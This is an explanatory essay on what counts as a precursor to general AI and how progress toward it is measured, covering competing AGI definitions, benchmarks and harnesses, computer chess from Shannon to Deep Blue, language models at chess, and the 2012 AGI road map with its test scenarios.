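# Precursors to general AI and how progress toward it is tracked

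## What counts as a precursor to general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work. Researchers agree on little beyond that, and differ over whether manual work counts, which people the machine has to match, and whether such a system already exists. A precursor to AGI is an ability, system or event that comes before AGI and is informative about it, because AGI requires it, grows out of it, or becomes more likely or closer once it has appeared. Since the 1950s people have proposed chess programs, puzzle scores and many other things as signs of progress, and each proposal rests on some idea, often unstated, of what AGI would be.

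Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, for systems that would rival the human brain and could serve in "essentially any phase of operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". Shane Legg independently came up with it in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, recounts this history.

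Researchers have disagreed about what counts as a step toward general AI since the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) came into use. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalled that some researchers around 2000 were frustrated with projects such as Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov, and wanted to return to building broadly capable machines. The term caught on as a way to express this complaint. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, heard it as a pejorative aimed at everybody else, and pointed out that many supposedly narrow goals, including game-playing, later helped the field advance.

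### Where to put the finish line

One common endpoint is a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. Burnell and colleagues use this endpoint and sort the capabilities into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. Older definitions also included physical skills. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car, and the "coffee test", often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. According to Mitchell, definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

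OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Taken literally, this includes plumbing and nursing, which the cognitive definition leaves out, and it requires machines to outperform people rather than just match them. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If she is right, the threshold can change without any change in the technology. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, discuss leaked documents according to which OpenAI and Microsoft made $100 billion in profits a condition for declaring AGI. They note that such a threshold gives companies reasons to postpone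 the declaration or keep it vague, whatever the technology can do.

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle tests for AI, calls automating most valuable work a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence. It defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". It argues that developers can make a system skilled at any given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, and that this skill then hides how poorly the system copes with anything new. For example, two programs might play a game equally well, one after a hundred practice games and the other after a hundred million. An employer would value them equally, but the first is much closer to AGI by ARC Prize's definition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, traces the idea to the AI researcher François Chollet, who formalised it in 2019.

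### Components, early versions and signals

People use "precursor" in at least three senses, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

A precursor can be a necessary component of general AI, and long-term memory is a plausible example. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of AI takeover, wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that AI agents still lagged humans at flexible long-term memory and at learning on the job. She said this explained why they did worse on long, open-ended projects even while beating experts at one-shot tasks. To establish that memory is a component of AGI, a researcher would have to show that systems without it fail at tasks inside the chosen definition, that they fail because they lack memory, and that no workaround would let them succeed. Ruling out workarounds is hard. Human psychology can suggest candidate components, but Burnell and colleagues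 concede that some aspects of human cognition may turn out not to matter for artificial systems. For instance, people with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics or play chess, whereas language models don't seem to separate language cleanly from those abilities.

A precursor can also be an early and weaker version of the final system. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, George Musser describes how Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes this case for the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text). A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first language models were barely articulate but could be asked to do an open-ended range of things. On this view, they were already general and only needed to get better. It would support this view if engineers reached the final system by improving the earlier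 one, without replacing its basic design, and if the improvements continued all the way to the end. Only the second condition can't be checked today, but the argument depends on it, and critics call assuming it the first-step fallacy.

In the loosest sense, a precursor is a signal that tends to come before AGI, whether or not AGI contains it or descends from it. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about dangerous AI, calling it the "coal mine canary" that people had named in advance over three decades. Naming it in advance matters because almost any impressive result can look like an omen afterwards.

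People usually trust a warning sign because it has been right before, as miners trusted canaries to detect gas. No signal of AGI has such a track record. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, note that the field has no resolved forecasts to calibrate against. The case for a precursor therefore depends mainly on the mechanism that is supposed to connect it to AGI. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI.

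In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) doubts that the methods will work as well in other fields. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and on its library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. Biology and business have nothing comparable. Marcus likens the result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, a stunning feat that did not generalise to much else. Yudkowsky and Marcus both expect the methods to work best where a machine can check the answer, but they disagree about how much of the world is like that. For forecasting AGI, the field that matters most is AI research. Sarma and colleagues would track it directly, and they call the degree to which AI speeds up AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains.

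### How the endpoint changes the list

Cotra thinks that "AGI" has become too easy to water down, and proposes a completely self-sufficient AI population as a different milestone. AI systems would meet it if, after every human suddenly died, they could, together with their chips, power plants and robots, keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely. At a minimum, robots would have to repair the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. To grow, the systems would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines and build new power stations. Eventually, they would also have to do new science as materials ran short.

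With this endpoint, an automated chip factory and a robot that can service an electrical transformer are both precursors in the component sense. They hardly count as precursors if the endpoint is purely cognitive. Burnell and colleagues list motor movements among the outputs a system might produce, but a model could match humans in all ten of their faculties while people still did every repair. OpenAI's definition falls somewhere between, depending on how much of the "economically valuable work" is physical. People who disagree about whether robotics is irrelevant to AGI or its main bottleneck may therefore hold the same beliefs about robots but have different endpoints in mind.

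Cotra's milestone also depends on what people deploy. If AI could run the power plants but humans still do, the AI population is not self-sufficient. Cotra considers this an advantage, expecting AI companies and chip makers to automate themselves within a couple of years of being able to. That is a separate forecast, and a reader could reject it while accepting the rest. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Cotra chose this milestone because of an interest in AI takeover. Hostile systems that killed every human before they could maintain their own hardware would be destroying themselves too. An economist worried about wages would have good reason to choose a different milestone.

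### Whether AGI has already arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither statement came with a definition, a test or a threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

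The better case that general AI already exists predates Astra. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 commentary in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and two colleagues, uses an informal definition of general AI: a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks a human can. It argues that critics hold machines to standards no person meets. Nobody knows everything, and people misremember and make confident mistakes, yet we credit them with general intelligence because they can converse and solve problems. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the commentary's three tiers of evidence, from lowest to highest: ordinary literacy and conversation; expert work, such as gold-medal olympiad results and doctoral-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The commentary judged that leading models had cleared the lower two tiers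 by February 2026, and few humans ever reach the third.

In Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, philosophers found gaps in the commentary by Chen and colleagues. Daniel Story noticed that it defines AGI by what humans can do but dismisses demands for a body and movement as biased toward humans. Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from outputs alone, because a large enough look-up table could produce the right answers to everything without understanding anything. He argued that how a system arrives at its answers matters too. Chen and colleagues answer objections about learning speed by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true of chess skill, but the argument rejects ARC Prize's definition outright, and someone who starts from that definition has no reason to accept it.

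Marcus, the most recent prominent critic to say that AGI has not arrived, argues that if it had, the Riemann proof would not have needed a human mathematician to guide it for months. This sets the bar very high, since generations of mathematicians failed to prove the hypothesis and nobody concluded that they lacked general intelligence. Marcus's point about checkable domains is stronger because it concerns generality. The AI researcher Joscha Bach also addresses generality when he remarks, in Musser, that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet first. Chen and colleagues have a respectable case on their own definition, at least if physical abilities are excluded. Their case does not extend to learning efficiency, and AGI has plainly not arrived by Cotra's standard.

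### The vocabulary of testing

Most attempts to improve on declarations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Astra has been tested on one called ARC-AGI-3, in which a system is put into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions and has to work out the goal.

A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. According to AGI Society, the same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting a model with what its tools add to deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still favour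 testing the whole system, since that is what people use.

A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same tasks as the machine. For example, Astra used fewer actions than ARC Prize's median human on 96% of levels. The result depends on who is in the group. Burnell and colleagues propose recruiting a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and giving them the same instructions and tools as the machine.

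A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high, for example 99.9%, that it no longer separates them. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often become saturated within two years of release. Contamination occurs when a system's training data includes test items or their answers, so the system can recall answers instead of reasoning. Test makers guard against this by keeping items private, but *ARC Prize 2025* describes new forms of contamination that arise because models' reasoning still depends on how well their knowledge covers the subject.

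Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Astra learned to get through the environments in fewer actions than most people, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read. Its score does not show whether it learns as efficiently as a human, because that depends on whether the training counts as part of the learning. ARC Prize said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

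### Ordering, rate and distance

Suppose system A scored 40 on a benchmark last year and its successor B scores 60 now. We can make a claim about order, that B is ahead of A, and a claim about rate, that the score rose 20 points in a year. Neither claim depends on knowing where AGI lies on the scale, or whether it is on the scale at all. The ordering is more robust because it holds however the scale is stretched, as long as scores stay in the same order. The rate is meaningful only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

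If AGI corresponds to a score *T* and the current system scores *s*, the distance to AGI is *T* − *s*, and at a constant rate of progress *r* the remaining time is (*T* − *s*)/*r*. Neither can be calculated without knowing *T*. The maximum score on a benchmark gives only the distance to a perfect score on that benchmark. With the standard harness, Astra was 37.3 points short of a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, and a different harness removed nearly all of that gap.

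Burnell and colleagues stipulate a *T*. They propose placing each system within the range of human scores on all ten faculties, so that one can measure its distance to the human median or to the 99th percentile. That distance applies only to their definition of AGI. Forecasts also vary widely with the definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work.

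## Chess as the test of machine thought, 1950 to 1997

Unlike AGI research, computer chess had an agreed goal, which was to beat the world champion. Until a machine did, anyone could look up how far the best program was behind, but people disagreed about what a win would prove.

The mathematician Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) contained the first published design for a chess program. Shannon admitted that the problem might have no practical importance, but hoped that solving it would help with harder ones, such as routing telephone calls, translating between languages, orchestrating a melody and logical deduction. Chess was suitable because its moves and goal are precisely defined, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, and its discrete structure fits a digital computer. Shannon also chose chess because people generally believed that playing it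 skilfully takes thought, so a machine that did so would "force us either to admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to narrow what we mean by "thinking".

Checkers and Go also have exact rules, but the historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, argues that researchers favored chess largely because of the culture around it. Chess had prestige as the pinnacle of intellect, a standard notation with a huge stock of recorded games, and a following among early programmers, whom employers sometimes recruited for their chess ability. It also had a rating system. Under the Elo system, a player rated *R* should score an average of 1 / (1 + 10^((*S* − *R*)/400)) points per game against an opponent rated *S*, counting a draw as half a point. A player should average 0.5 against an equal, about 0.76 against someone rated 200 points lower, and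 about 0.91 against someone rated 400 points lower. Ratings depend only on game results, so the system works for machines as well as people.

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who were writing a chess program, claimed that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". According to Ensmenger, they valued chess programs only as deliberate attempts to simulate human thought, so the machine had to find good moves the way a person would. Later enthusiasts mostly dropped this condition. Simon and Newell also forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, a prediction that Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* dates to 1957.

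### How a chess program chooses a move

A program could in principle play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards, but Shannon showed that this would take far too long. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side leads to roughly 1,000 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side lead to about 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

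A practical program therefore explores only the first few layers of this *game tree*, in which every branch is a legal move. Where it stops, it uses an *evaluation function* to estimate who is ahead. Shannon's example gives a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. A king counts for 200, so that checkmate outweighs everything else. The function subtracts Black's total from White's, takes off half a point for each badly placed white pawn, adds half a point for each badly placed black pawn, and adds 0.1 for each legal move White has beyond Black's number. If White has an extra rook and ten more legal moves, and Black has an extra bishop, the position scores 5 − 3 + 1 = +3.

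*Minimax* is the rule for carrying these scores back up the tree. White wants a high score and Black a low one, so the program assumes Black will answer each move with the reply worst for White. Shannon illustrated this with three white moves and three black replies to each. In the table below, the individual scores are invented, but the minimums match Shannon's.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Black chooses |
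|---|---|---|
| A | +6, +1, +3 | +1 |
| B | −7, +2, +9 | −7 |
| C | +4, −6, +8 | −6 |

White plays A and can count on +1. Move B offers the chance of +9, but only if Black blunders.

*Alpha-beta pruning* reaches the same answer as minimax but usually scores fewer positions. If the program reads the table from left to right, it scores all three replies to A first and finds that White can get +1. The first reply to B scores −7, so Black can hold White to −7 or worse. B is therefore inferior to A, and the program skips the other two replies. The first reply to C scores +4, so C could still be better than A, but the second scores −6, and the program skips the third. It has scored six positions, compared with nine for minimax. In the order B, C, A, it would have had to score all nine, so programs try to examine the likely best moves first.

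The savings grow quickly with depth. For three moves by each side, with 30 choices at each move, minimax scores 30⁶ positions, or 729 million. With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta scores 2 × 30³ − 1, or 53,999. At a microsecond per position, alpha-beta cuts the time from twelve minutes to about a twentieth of a second. Newell, Shaw and Simon share credit for the method with several people who found it independently, including the computer scientist John McCarthy.

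Stopping the search at any fixed depth can make a program misjudge a position. If it stops just after White's queen takes Black's, it counts White as a queen ahead, although Black is about to recapture. Shannon proposed continuing the search until the position is quiet. Even then, the program can miss a disaster one move past its limit, a problem programmers call the horizon effect.

Shannon expected a program that examined every move to a fixed depth to be "both slow and a weak player", and recommended exploring only promising moves. Human masters seemed to work that way. In one experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a master considered just 44 positions before choosing a move. But early selective programs relied on guesses about which moves to discard, and sometimes threw out good ones. Alpha-beta discards only branches that cannot change the answer. Ensmenger reports that researchers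 almost completely abandoned selective search after a program using minimax and alpha-beta won the first computer championships in the early 1970s. Exhaustive search was also attractive because a faster computer made the program stronger without any new ideas.

### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Kasparov had won their first match the year before. Forecasters had erred in both directions, even though they could see exactly how far the machines had to go. Simon and Newell's forecast came true thirty years late. The AI researcher Drew McDermott (1997) admitted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that after the first match he had told students computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans.

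Deep Blue ran on a 30-processor supercomputer with 480 custom chess chips. Each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, according to *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* by the engineer Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999). The whole machine averaged about 200 million positions a second, or about 36 billion in the three minutes typically allowed for a tournament move.

Deep Blue's designers prioritized chess knowledge over speed. Slides from the Hot Chips conference describe a plan to put every evaluation term from chess books onto the chip, add terms for every known weakness of computer players, and leave room to patch new weaknesses with external hardware. IBM's engineers could also adjust the evaluation between games. Deep Blue thus combined an enormous search with extensive chess knowledge that people had written in by hand. Shannon had called the inability to learn from mistakes the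 chief weakness of such programs, and Deep Blue still depended on its engineers to correct its mistakes.

Little of this work was useful outside games. Alpha-beta works wherever two players take turns, both see the whole position, and the program knows the rules and can judge who is ahead. Go meets most of those conditions, but programs using the chess methods played it badly because it allows up to 361 moves in a position and nobody knew how to write a good evaluation function for it. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned its own evaluation by playing against itself. The chips and the chess-book knowledge were useless even for checkers. Machines now do most of the tasks on Shannon's list, including translation, but modern translation systems learned from vast amounts of text and use almost nothing from minimax.

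### Why chess skill misled people

Those who expected more of a chess champion were reasoning from human players. Someone who becomes a grandmaster has learned from books and defeats, concentrated for hours and planned under pressure, and can do all of this elsewhere. The inference ran roughly as follows: people who are good at chess tend to be intelligent in other ways; this machine is very good at chess; therefore it is probably intelligent in other ways, or well on the way to being so. (The last clause is also a case of the first-step fallacy.)

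Chess skill is less closely tied to intelligence in people than the game's reputation suggests. *ChessBench* (2026), a note by Anthropic's model Claude, summarises a 2016 meta-analysis by Burgoyne and colleagues, which found an average correlation of about 0.24 between chess skill and cognitive ability, enough to account for about 6% of the variation in skill between players. The correlation was higher for numerical ability, at 0.35, and lower among ranked and adult players, at 0.11 to 0.14.

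Even a correlation of 0.9 would not have justified the inference. The correlation exists because people learn chess with the same brains they use for everything else, so whatever helps with chess tends to help elsewhere. Deep Blue's skill came from a source with no such connection. Similarly, a person who can lift a heavy weight can nearly always walk, but this doesn't imply that a crane can. Applying the human correlation to a machine would require evidence that the machine plays chess using abilities it could use on other problems. Newell, Shaw and Simon's condition required this kind of evidence, so their argument was better than the popular version, which relied only on the result.

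Many people responded to Shannon's choice by narrowing the concept of thinking. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter remarked in 1996. "Now, I realize it doesn't." Critics had good grounds for this with Deep Blue, because they knew in outline how it chose its moves and could see that the method would not let it do anything else. Narrowing the concept every time a machine succeeded, however, would let them dismiss any achievement. Deep Blue's win was still relevant to AI, and McDermott objected to commentators who were rushing to say otherwise. The match showed that a task people had regarded as the height of intellect could be done without general intelligence, which Newell, Shaw and Simon had not expected.

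### Racing fruit flies

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended his use of expensive computer time for chess by calling the game the *Drosophila* of AI. Geneticists study *Drosophila*, a fruit fly, because it is cheap and convenient and because much of what they learn from it applies to other organisms. McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, a review published weeks after Deep Blue's victory, used the same comparison to criticize computer chess. He wrote that it had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies to race. There would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

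McCarthy argued that problems harder than chess require mechanisms that tournament programmers had stopped working on because raw computing power won more games. One was selecting promising moves. Another was recognising that a move resembled one already found to be bad in a parallel position, and dropping it unless something had changed. One early Soviet program could do this, but its successors rejected the same moves millions of times over. A third was dividing a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, analysing each separately and then considering how they interact, as human players do. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32, where people would play almost as well as before but programs of the 1997 type would be unable to search deeply.

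Ensmenger reaches a similar conclusion but puts more weight on incentives. Chess programs improved visibly every year, while much of AI was falling short of its promises and losing funding. Prizes and tournaments rewarded winning, and exhaustive search was the surest way to win. On this account, the clear measure of progress that made chess attractive also drew researchers away from approaches that might have taught them more.

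Computer chess contributed alpha-beta, a real advance in search, and built a record of progress that few other areas of AI could match. A program first beat a human in tournament play in 1967, others reached master strength in the early 1980s, one beat a grandmaster in 1988, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. The same rating scale covered all of these results, whereas leading AI benchmarks now tend to saturate quickly. The ratings measured playing strength well but were a poor measure of progress in AI, because part of every gain came from faster hardware and the ratings could not separate that part from the gains due to better methods.

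McCarthy wanted tournaments to limit computation severely, for example to one second per move on a standard machine, so that programs could win only through better ideas. This would have removed the advantage of faster hardware, but a program that uses little computation can still be just as narrow. McCarthy was right, though, that champion-level chess needed far less computation than Deep Blue used. In 2018 Kasparov wrote in *Science* that a smartphone app can be stronger than Deep Blue. It is harder to know whether the abandoned mechanisms would have led to progress, since few people kept working on them.

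### Language models at the chessboard

Large language models make it possible to test the reverse, whether a system with broad abilities also learns to play chess. At first they did not. The early models that independent researcher Maxim Saplin tested won no games against a program that chose legal moves at random. Most either lost by breaking the rules of the exercise or shuffled pieces until time ran out.

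*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to more than 50 models. Each played 30 games against the random mover and could request the board and a list of legal moves. Models trained to reason at length before answering won 45.4% of their games on average, while the others won 0.7%. OpenAI's o3, at its medium setting, won every game. Against a chess engine, o3 at its low setting was rated about 758, slightly above the average player on Chess.com.

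Later models play better, but it is hard to say by how much. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 models led a chess leaderboard after a significant gain over the previous generation. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1,869 on one leaderboard in April 2026, while *ChessBench* gave the same model 1,149 on another in July. If both ratings were on the same scale, a player rated 1,869 would take about 98% of the points against one rated 1,149. The ratings evidently depend heavily on the opponents and the rules of the test. Both ratings are far below grandmaster level, which starts at about 2,500.

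Part of the trouble is keeping track of the board. *ChessBench* reports that a Claude Opus model made legal moves 8% of the time unaided and 73% of the time when given a list of them. It concludes that language models lack an adequate internal model of the board. But the list also spares the model from working out which moves are legal, so the result doesn't show whether it failed to track the board or to work out the legal moves. Models also make simpler mistakes with notation. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), 14.4% of Claude Opus's answers were not valid chess notation, compared with 0.07% of GPT-4o's.

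Memorised games could also inflate the models' scores, so Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 newly generated positions, each with one best move. In December 2025 the best model solved fewer than 40%. Five human players each tried a sample of 20, and the top two solved 75%. Those two were rated 2,400 and 2,035, and the lower-rated one outscored a player rated 2,265, so a sample this small gives only a rough idea of how a model's score compares with human skill.

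In 2026, general language models were still playing chess like club players or worse. Some of their skill came from general ability, but how much is uncertain because developers rarely disclose how much chess is in their training data. Before Grok 4 lost to o3 in the final of a 2025 tournament, Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, called its earlier wins a "side effect" and said that the company "spent almost no effort on chess", according to the BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament*. Targeted training does help, though, and *ChessArena* (2025) reports significant gains from training a small model specifically on chess.

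A language model can also get its chess skill from a chess engine. In October 2026 researchers at Princeton released Queen, which joins a small language model to a board-reading network from the engine Leela Chess Zero. Queen is rated 2,697, as strong as a grandmaster. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) reports that the language model without the network is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games, while the network alone is rated 2,987. The language model lets Queen explain its moves, but Queen is rated 290 points lower than the network alone.

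## The 2012 road map and the problem of measuring halfway

Researchers who wanted to build general intelligence had no equivalent of computer chess's rating scale or its champion to beat. In October 2009, a group of them met at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, to see whether they could at least agree on a road map. Twelve people wrote up the results, including Sam Adams of IBM, Ben Goertzel, Joscha Bach and the developmental psychologist Matthew Schlesinger. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) argued that the greatest obstacle, apart from the technical problems, was the lack of a common framework for comparing results. For example, nearly every project that gave its system a robot or simulated body had done so in a way that nobody else could reproduce.

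The group thought a detailed scale for AGI was practically impossible, because human intelligence is too varied. They borrowed a rougher goal from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who wrote in 2005 that human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. Nilsson wanted engineers to build a single system that people could teach to do any of those jobs, rather than thousands of special-purpose machines.

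### A landscape in place of a route

A technology road map normally shows milestones between a known start and a desired result. Adams and colleagues admitted that they began with "neither a well-defined starting point nor a commonly agreed upon target result". They chose as their target a system that could match, and possibly exceed, people across the full breadth of cognitive abilities. Choosing a starting point was harder because each approach to AGI began somewhere different. They eventually used the human child and drew a landscape that runs from birth to adulthood.

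The landscape has two axes. One follows the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of individual development, in which infants learn to perceive and move, young children form mental images and learn language, older children reason about classes and numbers, and adolescents reason about hypothetical events. The other follows Lev Vygotsky, who stressed the social side of development. Children first think out loud and later silently, they do things with a teacher's help that they cannot yet do alone, and they adopt their culture's tools, such as books and calculators. Full human-level intelligence lies in the far corner, where both kinds of development are complete.

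The group also adopted, with small changes, twelve requirements that John Laird and Robert Wray had drawn up for general systems. The most basic is that the system should handle a new task without anyone reprogramming it. Others are that it can hold beliefs about things it is not currently perceiving, use knowledge about its own thinking, and keep learning. Deep Blue fails the basic requirement, and so does Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. To move Watson into insurance, engineers would have had to rewrite much of it, which Adams and colleagues compared to performing brain surgery on a person who faces a new kind of task.

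Finally, they listed fourteen areas of competence: perception, actuation (moving and using tools), memory, attention, reasoning, planning, learning, communication, social interaction, emotion, motivation, modelling of oneself and others, building and creation, and quantitative skill. They called the list intuitive and deliberately left it unordered. Researchers in developmental robotics usually started with perception and movement, while those who preferred logic started with language and inference, so any fixed order would have favoured one group.

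Laird and Wray had warned that a system that meets some of their requirements may not be extendable to the rest, or may lose existing abilities when someone tries to extend it. The workshop left this problem to individual research groups, but it matters a great deal for measuring partial progress.

### The test scenarios

To turn the landscape into tests, the group proposed scenarios, each combining a set of tasks with an environment. They counted seven but described only six in detail. The seventh is presumably Nilsson's employment test, which appears on their map as the destination.

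In general video-game learning, a system would play many games, including some its developers had never seen. It would receive the picture and sound, act through a controller and have no access to the program underneath. The score would reach it as something like pleasure or pain, and it would have to discover the rules by experiment. The group thought that even Pong might be too hard to begin with. (DeepMind tried something similar with Atari games a few years later.)

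Other scenarios resemble a child's education. In a preschool, a robot or simulated character would play with blocks, talk with people and take adapted versions of the tests that psychologists give young children. In one test, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam watches. Sam leaves, Ben moves the ball to a blue box, and Sam comes back. The system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. In the reading scenario, the system would work through the grade-school curriculum, starting with picture books and eventually judging an author's purpose and fairness. In a related scenario, it would retell a story as a film sequence or describe a film in words.

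School learning would put the system in a real high-school classroom, as a character on a big screen. Recording equipment, or hidden human staff if necessary, would translate everything into symbols, so the system would not need to see or hear. Researchers could then work on reasoning before vision was solved. The system would have to keep up academically with human students, who would also fill in surveys about its social behaviour. Evaluators could also measure how its presence affected the other students' learning.

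The coffee test grew out of a 2007 interview in which Wozniak doubted that any robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Adams and colleagues worked out a procedure in which the householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots. The robot knocks, explains itself and goes in when invited. It must find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room without hitting the furniture or the pets. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. The group estimated that a ten-year-old could pass in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice in different kitchens.

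They also thought that cheating would be extremely difficult. A developer could store a database of every coffee maker on the market, but programming the hand movements for every kitchen in advance would cost too much. The only economical approach would be to build a robot that could learn household chores in general. This is a guess about engineering costs. People once made a similar guess about chess, when they could not see how a machine might play well without thinking.

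The group suggested that if a system performed well on tasks from 25% of the areas of competence, in several scenarios, its creators could claim interesting progress. At 50% they could claim very substantial progress, and at 90% that they were almost there. A program without a body could plausibly reach 50%, or seven of the fourteen areas, through reasoning, communication, memory, planning, quantitative skill, social interaction and modelling of others, even if it could not handle physical objects. Adams and colleagues offered the percentages only as a qualitative guide. They conceded that they had no obvious way to measure progress precisely, and that their lists were probably neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI.

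### Ten components, of which six do almost nothing

Counting areas makes sense if a half-built system shows about half the abilities, but one of the road map's contributors had already argued that it might show almost none. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) noted that their colleagues disagreed about every proposed test, including the coffee test. Some AGI researchers were sure that only a system well on the way to AGI could pass, while others expected that a narrow program could. The only way to find out was for many people to try hard for a long time. Goertzel and Wigmore suspected that the difficulty came from the nature of general intelligence and that better test design would not remove it.

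In their example, a system with all ten components of AGI has human-level intelligence, one with eight is dramatically impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything. They called this dependence among the components *cognitive synergy*. Nobody has a real list of ten components. They suspected that many routes to AGI exist, each with different components, but expected every route to behave in roughly this way.

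As a hypothetical example, suppose the complete system scores 100 on some test and each missing component divides the score by three.

| Components in place | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 4 | 11 | 33 | 100 |

A team with six components has done more than half the work and scores 1. The last component alone adds 67 points. If synergy were the only difficulty, the team could still measure its progress, because each new component triples the score. With a sensitive enough test, the results would form a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

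The argument therefore also depends on a premise about competitors. Goertzel and Wigmore suppose that for any task, some system much simpler than any six of the components does that task much better than the six do. They call the combination *tricky cognitive synergy*. A narrow program that scored 40 on the test above would beat the general system at every stage shown except the last. They expect simpler systems to do better because a component of a general system has to cooperate with many others as well as do its own job, which makes it more complicated and harder to build. That matched their experience with OpenCog, Goertzel's AGI project, where fitting a process tightly to the others usually took more work than preparing a similar one to run alone.

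Progress would also be testable if only this premise held. Without synergy, a general system might improve steadily while losing to specialists, and a tester could track its improvement by leaving the specialists out of the comparison. If both premises hold, scores don't show whether a project is on the right path. A system two-thirds of the way to AGI would be expected to score badly, and the easiest way to score well is to build something narrow.

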